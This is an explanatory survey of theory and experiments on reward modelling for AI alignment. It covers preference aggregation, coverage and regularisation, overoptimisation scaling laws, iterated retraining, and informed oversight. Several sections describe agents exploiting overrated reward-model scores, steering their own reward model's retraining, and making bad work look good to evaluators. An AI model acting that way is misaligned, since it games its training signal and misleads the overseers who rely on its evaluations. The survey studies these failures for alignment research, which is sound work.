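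Leike and colleagues attach four caveats to the existence argument. The reward model may be too small to represent the function, the function may take more feedback to learn than people can provide, the model may generalise wrongly, and the trained agent may not stay close enough to acceptable behaviour. Unlimited feedback and a large enough model remove the first two. The third remains because the argument assumes training on "the right distribution". A reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never been in, or it can't steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad ones, and they knew of no principled way to ensure this. The argument also assumes that the evaluator's feedback reveals which behaviour is acceptable.

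### When evaluators differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when judgements depend on *hidden context*, which is information the reward model doesn't receive. This may be who the evaluator is, their mood, or which of several criteria they were told to apply.

Suppose 60% of evaluators value output A at 1 and output B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, at 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94 compared with 0.60 for A. But if everyone picks the output they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model is trained only on these choices, so it scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. More feedback only makes this estimate more precise.

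In general, the reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory, which here means an output's average probability of winning against the other outputs. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any output any score, and a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises the learned reward produces the output with the highest Borda count.

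*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which builds on this theorem, gives an example in which the reward model rejects the majority's first choice. Five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda voting can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head, and describes this as a failure that reward modelling inherits.

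Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count can disagree with the average values even when the majority agrees with them on every pair. In the colours example, suppose the three blue voters value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. The averages are then 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. The majority ranks every pair in the same order as the averages, but red still comes first in the Borda count.

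If green is removed, blue wins by 60% to 40%. Green is nobody's favourite, but including it changes which of the other two the reward model scores higher. The objective therefore depends partly on which outputs evaluators compare. In reward modelling, the agent produces those outputs, so they change when developers retrain it.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like random noise that has the same distribution for every output and is independent between outputs. Ordinary carelessness may meet this condition, but the differences between the evaluators of A and B do not, because the group that slightly prefers A is different from the group that badly wants B.

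It is also not obvious that people want the average. A system that follows averages gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. The average does better than a Borda vote in their main example, where the vote leads a college-admissions chatbot to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying. But under Borda voting, evaluators can gain by misreporting what they prefer.

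Their experiment used a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which standard each evaluator had used. The researchers then tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The harmlessness model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

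All this applies even if, like the original proposal, we set aside disagreement between users and consider a single assisted evaluator. When A(k−1) helps a person judge A(k), the verdict depends on what the person asked and what A(k−1) reported. If the reward model receives only the work under evaluation, that help is hidden context. For example, the evaluator may prefer one chapter of a novel to another when the assistant comments on its prose, but not when the assistant comments on its plot. Giving the reward model a record of the help would remove this source of disagreement, but the reward would then depend on which help was given.

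### Noise that carries information

The A and B example assumes perfectly consistent evaluators, but the result depends on how consistent they are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model each evaluator's choices with a personal Bradley-Terry formula, in which values lie between 0 and 1 and a number β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. At β = 10, the 60% who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. A then wins only about 44% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly prefers B. At β = 20, the first group chooses A 88% of the time, so A wins 53% of comparisons and the reward model wrongly prefers it, with the switch at about β = 16.

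So more reliable evaluators can make the learned objective worse, as measured by average value, because their choices reveal that a preference is slight only if they sometimes go against it.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, even with unlimited people. At β = 20, for some population, the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing what to do) is about ten times as good as the one that training finds. Ordinary reward modelling has a worst case of at least about β and at most a multiple of β². If the agent must also stay close to the model it started from, as it usually must in practice, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if developers draw the two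 outputs of a pair in a correlated way.

In an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, the goal is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival policy. This achieves β/2 in all these settings, the best possible. But it doesn't solve the problem in the example, because it also picks A when A and B are the only options and evaluators are consistent.

### Data that fit more than one answer

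No better fitting method can fix the error in the example, because the comparisons don't determine which option has the higher average value. If the 60% instead valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, A's average would be 0.96 and B's would be 0.40. The comparisons would still split 60 to 40 in favour of A, so a method that uses only comparisons has to treat the original population and this one alike, and it will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in general for any method without a random element.

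Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. When the reward isn't identifiable, even unlimited feedback leaves a set of rewards that fit equally well, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the feasible set. Several results from 2026 describe how large this set can be.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models evaluators who don't look equally hard at everything. An evaluator's choice depends on the difference in reward between the options, how much attention the evaluator gives that difference, and what the evaluator picks by default. For any assumed rewards and amounts of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. If a person keeps choosing the longer of two reports, for example, those choices don't show whether the person values length or just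 defaults to it when tired. Training a larger reward model or collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't help.

A reward model can deal with disagreement by predicting a range of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each output a spread of possible scores, and judged outputs by the pessimistic end of the spread. In the jailbreak test, this pessimism lowered the rate at which one version preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without it, the same version did worse than an ordinary reward model. But comparisons don't fully determine the spread either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. It supplements the comparisons with labels that record whether a single output clears each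 of two fixed thresholds. Together these labels determine both the average and the spread.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) finds that comparisons cannot identify the individual objectives when evaluators weigh several. With two objectives, the only ambiguity is which is which, provided the compared outputs are varied enough. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the comparisons equally well.

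This matters for outer alignment because people often treat unlimited feedback as the ideal case. The threshold labels do help, but they help because the people giving them are answering a different question.

### Preferences that no score can express

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers to one prompt. The first beats the second two times out of three, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each answer should score log 2 higher than the one it beats, so the differences around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2. Differences between real scores always add up to zero around a cycle, so no reward model fits these preferences.

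A reward model that can't distinguish some of the answers may miss the circle. If it treats the first and third as identical, it gives them the same score and predicts an even split where the true split is two to one. Dong and colleagues proved that the error above the unavoidable minimum is the sum of two parts. The first comes from distinctions the model fails to make, and the second from preferences among the answers it does distinguish that no single score can express. Finer distinctions reduce the first part and tend to increase the second.

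In their experiments on three sets of real preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a model of intermediate detail. This happens in practice because fitting is imperfect. With perfect fitting, extra detail couldn't increase the total, because the model could ignore it, but the total still wouldn't fall to zero. When the evaluators' preferences form a circle, the agent pursues a ranking they don't hold, however the reward model handles the circle.

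### Small errors and large regret

Even if there is one true reward and evaluators follow the formula, a reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the outputs the agent chooses.

Suppose one output in a thousand is of an odd type worth 3 points, and the rest are split evenly between outputs worth 4 and outputs worth 6. The reward model scores every output correctly except the odd type, which it scores at 13, 10 points too high. Its mean error on the data is just 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, but an agent that seeks the highest score produces only the odd type. People then get 3 points when they could have had 6, a *regret* of 3. This is also worse than the untrained model, which gave them about 5 on average.

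Truly unlimited data would expose this error, because evaluators would compare the odd type with other outputs as often as necessary. The error can survive if the reward model is too small to distinguish the odd type from something good, or if the type never appears in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more general point that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the outputs they cover.

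Surprisingly little optimisation is enough to find such an error. Liu and colleagues discuss best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the example, the chance that at least one answer is of the odd type is 1% with ten answers and 63% with a thousand.

Some errors are more harmful than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates scoring a bad output above the best one, as happens here, from giving a bad output a middling score. The second error doesn't change which output is optimal, but it can slow training if the agent starts out more likely to produce the bad output than the best one. Average error doesn't distinguish these cases.

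What connects training error to regret is *coverage*, or how well the data represent the outputs that a policy would produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by

C(π) = the average, over the outputs that policy π produces, of π(a) / π_ref(a),

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model whose outputs the evaluators compared. A policy that always produces the odd type does so a thousand times as often as the reference policy, so C = 1000. Its average error is a thousand times the average error on the data, or 10 points. The reference policy itself has C = 1, and for it the reassuring figure of 0.01 is correct.

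An agent that simply maximises the learned reward is safe only if the data cover every policy it might adopt. With a fixed dataset, the most one can hope for is that the agent does about as well as the best policy the data cover well.

### When regularisation helps

*Regularisation* here means subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the reference policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues argue that this is too weak, and use the chi-squared divergence, which in effect averages π/π_ref itself. For a policy that produces only the odd type, the KL penalty is log 1000, or about 6.9, and the chi-squared penalty is 1000. The reward model scores the odd type about 8 points above the average output, so a KL penalty of strength 1 doesn't cancel the gain.

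Working out the best policy in the example under each penalty gives the following figures.

| Penalty | Strength | Share of odd outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| None | – | 100% | 3.00 |
| KL | 1 | 66% | 3.94 |
| KL | 2 | 5% | 5.35 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.5% | 5.49 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.97 |

The KL penalty works reasonably well once it is strong enough. The best strength here is about 2, which achieves roughly a third of the possible improvement. A stronger penalty keeps the agent from good outputs as well as bad ones, and a weaker one lets it produce the odd type. The chi-squared penalty achieves nearly all of the improvement, because it penalizes the agent only slightly for making a common output twice as common but very heavily for making a rare output dominant. Huang and colleagues construct their own case in which no strength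 of the KL penalty does comparably well.

Their theorem rests on four conditions:

- Evaluators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with one true reward that lies between 0 and some maximum R.
- Both outputs in every comparison come from the reference policy.
- The agent is able to represent the best policy under the penalty, which amounts to saying that the reward model could represent the true reward.
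- The rewards implied by the agent's policies stay within a bounded range V.

With a suitable strength of penalty, the regret relative to any policy π* is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of policies the agent could represent, and δ the accepted chance of failure. As n grows, the regret shrinks to zero for every policy with finite coverage. This is about as close as the theory comes to a positive answer for unlimited feedback.

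This result is still demanding. If true rewards range over 10 points, e^(2R) is about 485 million. The right penalty strength also depends on quantities that developers don't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. More recent guarantees are similar. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model instead of penalizing the agent, but its guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the data cover a good policy well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also bounds regret by the coverage of a single policy.

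According to a theorem by Song and colleagues, restated in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need data that cover everything, while methods that let the agent generate new outputs during training need only partial coverage. New outputs let the agent discover what the reward model scores highly, but they don't bring new human judgements, so they can't correct a reward model that is wrong about what the agent discovers.

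These guarantees are of limited help to recursive reward modelling for two reasons. First, they compare the agent with policies the data already cover, while the recursion is meant to train agents for work that earlier systems couldn't do. If the reference policy writes a really good novel once in a billion attempts, a policy that always writes such novels has a coverage coefficient of about a billion. Second, evaluators may disagree. Huang and colleagues proved that when evaluators' preferences don't come from a single reward, coverage of one good policy is no longer enough for any method.

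### What remains of Hubinger's uncertainty

Hubinger considered a version of reward modelling in which the agent halts in situations unlike those it was trained on, and the user can inspect the internal workings of both the agent and the reward model. Outer alignment then requires that, in the limit, the reward model is correct in every situation the agent believes is like its training. Hubinger thought this was very hard to determine, because it depends on the quality of the user's feedback, how hard it is to train a detector of unfamiliar situations, whether the reward model becomes an optimiser, and how far the agent can trick the user into thinking it is doing a good job.

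The theory now covers part of the first factor. It predicts which output the reward model will rank first when evaluators disagree or choose inconsistently, and it identifies some questions that comparisons can never settle. It is less useful for feedback about internal workings, which doesn't come as a choice between two outputs.

Coverage measures exactly how much an agent can lose by moving into situations unlike those in the data. The chi-squared penalty can keep the agent near the data without a separate detector for unfamiliar situations. Whether anyone can build a reliable detector is still an open practical question.

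These theorems barely address the last two factors. They treat a reward model as a function from outputs to scores, so they cannot represent a reward model with aims of its own. They also treat the evaluator's choices as noisy evidence of the true reward. If an agent can make bad work look good to the evaluator, the choices are evidence of how good the work looks, and a reward model that fits them perfectly will reward the deception.

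## What happens when an agent is optimised against a reward model that keeps being retrained?

The coverage guarantees assume a fixed set of evaluator comparisons, but developers usually work in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the agent's latest outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the agent again. The agent therefore influences its own reward model's training data, which makes the outcome of training harder to predict.

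### What agents do to a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The reward model learned from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. In most runs, a program that knew the real score made the comparisons in place of a person, and new comparisons kept arriving as the agent learned.

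The researchers then took the reward model from their best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

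Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. If it was still learning, an exploit soon made up a noticeable share of the agent's play, the annotator marked it down, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. Performance sometimes dipped in the meantime, especially with noisy labels. This is good evidence for retraining, but the conditions were favourable because the annotator was a program that had access to the game score and so never mistook an exploit for good play.

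*Overoptimisation* means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised agents against the smaller models and measured true reward with the large one.

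For best-of-n sampling they found

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in true reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, R is d − 0.1d². True reward peaks at d = 5, with a gain of 2.5, and is back to zero at d = 10.

In practice, best-of-n sampling alone would never reach this peak. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, a distance of about 3.2, and the formula they had fitted on up to 1,000 samples predicted the result.

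Reinforcement learning moves the agent much further, and follows a different curve:

R = d(α − β log d).

This peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

The two coefficients roughly match two kinds of Goodhart's law described earlier. If a reward model's errors were only normally distributed noise, unrelated to quality, true reward would rise more slowly than the reward model predicted but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and the β term, mainly to outputs unlike the training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. An agent with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as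 one with 1.2 billion.

They warn that the curves may break down once agents are capable enough to deliberately manipulate the reward model. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what evaluators label as better and what people want.

### How far later work supports the curves

Later work has found the same general pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises the learned score, while true performance improves for a time and then often regresses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the agent directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the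 rise and fall.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, the best of N random answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. An agent with KL budget K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which is about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. The number of comparisons also limits the agent. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the agent cannot do better than pick the best of those 2M.

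The KL budget should therefore grow only in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the budget can double, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M 99.0%, and M itself 57.1%. The experiments clearly show that returns to data diminish quickly. The square root is harder to confirm, although results from the two larger reward models significantly favoured it when labels were free of noise.

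The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without information about the rewards. Retraining breaks this assumption, because new comparisons concentrate on whatever the reward model has already trained the agent to produce. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### A KL penalty mostly stops the agent sooner

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, true reward depended only on how far the agent ended up from its starting point. A penalty made the agent settle earlier, much as stopping training early would. It did not measurably improve true reward at any given distance, and it widened the gap between the learned score and the true one. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

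KL divergence is also a crude measure of the changes in an agent that matter. An agent can diverge a long way without affecting either reward, and a very small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. In repeated training, if each round penalises divergence from the previous round's agent, the agent can stay within an acceptable distance every time and still end up far from the original.

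### Four rounds of retraining

Retraining ought to help because the new comparisons cover the unfamiliar outputs that cause the fall. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a fresh reward model for every round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It doesn't change the α term, so retraining does nothing about ordinary noise. Each round also adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The formula must fail for large k, since otherwise endless retraining would give unlimited reward.

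Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models. The agent had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model again replaced the human. They collected preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round, repeated most configurations with eight random seeds, and compared three choices that developers have to make.

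Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round. Agents from the first round fell to negative true reward beyond a KL divergence of about 200, but by the fourth round all three options kept it positive. The drawback of pooling is that the training set grows with every round.

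Optimising the agent against the averaged scores or weights of all the reward models so far was no better overall than using only the newest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data.

Restarting from the original agent in every round was the most robust approach. Agents that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average true reward at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of earlier agents gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

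Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every choice. The levelling off is consistent with the log k term in Gao and colleagues' formula. But the formula describes an agent that continues from where it stopped, because the distances add up only in that case, and that variant did worst. Their assumption that α and β stay constant looks wrong for an agent that has already learned to exploit a reward model.

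The advantage of restarting shows that a better reward model does not automatically repair a damaged agent. Prolonged training makes an agent's outputs less varied, and if the agent no longer produces good answers, the reward model cannot reinforce them.

### The agent as leader, the reward model as follower

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard retraining has a more basic flaw. They treat it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The agent, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters φ, is the follower. Retraining finds φ*(θ), the parameters with the lowest loss on the outputs of agent θ. If J is the agent's average score minus its KL penalty, then the agent's score after retraining is

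F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

A small change in θ affects F by changing the agent's outputs, and also by changing the reward model that results from them. The chain rule separates the two effects:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Standard training follows only ∂J/∂θ, as if the reward model were fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the remaining part the *parameter-steering* term. They prove that following the whole gradient amounts to ordinary training on an *effective reward*

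r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y),

for prompt x and output y. Here I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters if training gave y slightly more weight, and ḡ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the average score of the agent's outputs. The added term is positive when training on y would make the reward model more generous to the agent overall.

Without this term, what they call *alignment collapse* can happen. The agent exploits an error in the reward model, retraining shifts the model, and the agent then exploits whatever the model now overrates.

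The problem arises even in a reward model with a single parameter φ, which gives each answer φ points per page. Suppose a one-page answer is truly worth 2 points and a three-page answer 1 point. For any positive φ, a standard agent writes three pages. Retraining on those answers gives φ = 1/3, so the long answer correctly scores 1. But the short answer now scores only 1/3, so the agent has no reason to switch. An agent that took retraining into account would choose the short answer, because its score after retraining would be 2 if it always wrote one page and 1 if it always wrote three.

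The reward model in this example is too simple to score both answers correctly, and the agent's choice determines which one it scores correctly. This happens even though everyone is honest, the feedback is accurate, and retraining corrects the error that the agent exploited.

### Is an agent that anticipates retraining safer?

Gauthier and colleagues describe an optimal leader as "naturally self-correcting", because it discounts outputs that the reward model currently overrates. In their proofs, they assume that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has exactly one minimum. In their main setting, the reward model also learns from the true utility of each output.

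Under squared error, an output influences the reward model in proportion to the error in its score. If the reward model matches the true utility on everything the agent can produce, the steering term vanishes, apart from small effects of regularisation, and anticipation makes no difference. Gauthier and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In a simulated task, replacing a small reward model with a larger one largely removed the collapse under standard training. Keeping the full history of outputs also brought standard training close to the true optimum, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' result on pooling.

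The steering term matters when the reward model can't fit the true rewards, and it can then make outcomes worse. Suppose a reward model gives φ points to a polite answer and −φ to a rude one, while polite answers are truly worth 1 and rude ones −10. A standard agent is always polite, so retraining gives φ = 1, and people get a true value of 1 per answer.

An agent that anticipates retraining can raise its average score from 1 to about 1.68 by making about 19% of its answers rude. The strong disapproval of those answers pushes φ up to about 2.75, so the reward model overrates the polite ones. The average true value falls to −1.14. Both conditions hold in this example, since the loss is strongly convex and the feedback is the true utility.

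F contains only the reward model's scores, so an agent that maximises F benefits from higher scores whether or not they are accurate. Gauthier and colleagues note that the steering term gives "a positive implicit bonus" to outputs that push the reward model to overestimate them. Adding this term conflicts with Hubinger's hope that a myopic agent would not try to influence its overseers. Whether anticipation is safer therefore depends on how the reward model is wrong, which strong convexity does not determine.

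Strong convexity is also unrealistic for neural networks. Gauthier and colleagues checked their simulated reward model at 81 points during training, and the condition failed at every one. They also found that a simpler approximation of the steering term, which ignores the curvature of the loss, usually pointed in almost the same direction as the full expression. This supports using the approximation, but when the loss has several minima, neither version reliably predicts where retraining will take the reward model.

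### The correction, tested on a small language model

*Foresighted policy optimisation* is the name of their remedy, and it differs from full anticipation in an important way. The exact steering term is too expensive to compute for large models, so they replace it with a score for each output on its own:

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the output's true utility and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the output would change its own score. This lowers the score of overrated outputs and raises the score of underrated ones. In the example of the rude answers, it would keep the agent polite, because a reward model with φ = 1 gives a rude answer −1 when its true value is −10.

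The approximation is thus safer than the thing it approximates, but only because it contains the true utility, U. Developers who knew U for every candidate would have little need for a reward model. For ordinary use, Gauthier and colleagues propose a *lookahead* version that uses the reward model's last update to estimate its error. If the update lowered an output's advantage over a reference answer, the reward model had probably been overrating that output. In their test, this estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

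The test ran for 500 steps with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. At each step the agent wrote eight short answers, the method chose one, and the agent learned to produce it. A larger language model then compared how the final agents answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
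| Correction with true utility, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Correction with true utility, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The 63% is hard to attribute to foresight. The correction used the true utility of all eight candidates at each step, while standard training used it only for the chosen answer and a reference answer. The "true utility" was only the likelihood that a frozen copy of the starting model assigned to the answer, so some of the improvement may come from staying close to that model, as a KL penalty would ensure. Some of the corrected agent's answers declined to give information, which may also have helped because the judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods.

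The lookahead test is the fairer one, but its evidence is weak. The one-sided p-value is 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and each method had a single training run. The experiment trained only the reward model's last layer, which makes the loss convex, so it avoids the difficulty that training all the layers would pose.

### Updating the reward model without new judgements

New human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step without new comparisons. Their reward model receives the agent's internal activations as well as the text of each answer. After each step, they train it on the pair of answers it scored highest and lowest, treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. An extra loss term spreads the scores apart, because they tend to bunch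 together as the agent's answers become more alike.

The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same training without it, with little extra computation. The activations may well help the reward model keep up with a changing agent. But the training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking, so if it scores an exploit highest, the update widens the gap between the exploit's score and the others. In the Atari experiments, retraining worked because the new labels came from outside the reward model and could contradict it.

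### Where training ends depends on how it got there

When the reward model keeps being retrained, the same evaluator can lead to different agents. Hubinger's limiting tree, however, treats the evaluator's feedback as if it determined the result of a single step of reward modelling.

Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a simple case. The agent's output is a list of numbers, the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them, and true utility is highest at one ideal output. The agent chooses the output that maximises the current score minus a penalty for large outputs, and this output points in the same direction as the weights. The reward model then trains only on that output, which can change the length of the weight vector but not its direction, so the initial direction persists however many times the model is retrained.

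In a version that uses their simulation's settings, where the ideal output is worth 10, training starts from small weights. It ends at a true utility of about 5.0 if those weights point straight at the ideal, about 3.1 if they start 30 degrees off, and about 0.7 if they start 60 degrees off. In all three cases, the evaluator has the same preferences and makes no mistakes.

The outcome still depends on the starting point when the agent anticipates retraining. In the example of the one-page and three-page answers, an agent that follows the full gradient ends up writing only short answers if fewer than about 71% of its answers are long at the start, and only long ones if more are. In the second case, switching gradually to short answers would lower its score before raising it.

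A reward model that can represent the evaluator's judgements exactly, and that keeps comparisons of every possible output, would avoid these traps. But when evaluators disagree, there may be no score that represents their judgements. In the earlier example of five people ranking colours, the reward model scores red highest if people compare all three colours equally often. Suppose the agent then produces mostly red and sometimes blue, and developers keep only the newest comparisons. Three of the five people prefer blue to red, so the next reward model scores blue higher. If the agent had produced mostly red and sometimes green, red would have kept the higher score. More comparisons per round would not change either result.

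"Reward modelling run to perfection" is therefore an incomplete description. A complete one would also specify the initial agent and reward model, which old comparisons the developers keep, and whether the agent restarts each round. Hubinger's tree contains such a process at every level, so the tree depends on these details as well as on the evaluators' judgements.

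## What if the agent knows something that its assisted evaluator does not?

Even if evaluators agreed with one another, the reward model predicted their verdicts exactly, and retraining had removed every exploit, training would still reward the agent for what its evaluators believe about its work. In recursive reward modelling, these beliefs are a safe guide only if, at every level, the human and A(k−1) together understand whatever A(k) knows that bears on its output.

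Suppose an agent that designs transit systems has learned from millions of maintenance records that a cheap kind of rail joint tends to crack after eight winters on clay soil. No single record shows this, and no engineer has noticed it. After the usual checks with A(k−1), the evaluator rates a design with the cheap joints at 8 points and a sturdier design at 6. The true values are 3 and 6. Training therefore teaches the agent to propose the cheap joints, even if it doesn't aim to deceive anyone. An agent that hadn't learned the pattern might also propose them, but only by accident.

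### Informed oversight and universality

Paul Christiano calls the problem of giving evaluators this understanding *informed oversight*. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, considers a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A according to B's estimate of how good A's output is. The reward works as intended if B's estimate is *efficient* relative to A, meaning that A can't predict which way it is wrong. B can be smarter than A and know far more overall but still fail this test, because A needs only one relevant fact that B lacks to predict B's error.

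An evaluator could refuse to approve anything they don't understand. This would waste much of what the agent has learned, since some designs work well for reasons found only in the records. It also wouldn't catch the problem with the rail joints, because the evaluator believes they understand that design.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer for which this problem can't arise. Let C be the computation we are worried about, such as training an agent and then using it. Let A[C] be the system that oversees C, such as a person with assistants. A[C] should need only slightly more computing power than C. We learn A[C]'s beliefs by asking it, but we infer C's beliefs from its behaviour, because C may not answer honestly, or at all. For example, we might infer from a chess program's moves that it rates a position as winning.

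A[C] *epistemically dominates* C if we would still trust A[C] after learning what both of them believe. In symbols,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ],

where X is any bounded quantity, E is our own expectation, E_A is A[C]'s expectation, and Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. Let X be the number of joints that will crack within ten years. Suppose the evaluator expects 3, while the agent's choices imply that it expects 300. If we knew both figures and how the agent had learned from the records, we would expect about 300, so the evaluator doesn't dominate the agent. A method of building overseers is *ascription universal* if A[C] dominates C for every computation C.

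A universal overseer would support a short argument for outer alignment. If the agent chooses plan P over plan Q, it does so because the overseer expects P to turn out better. We trust the overseer's expectation over anything the agent knows, so we expect P to turn out better too.

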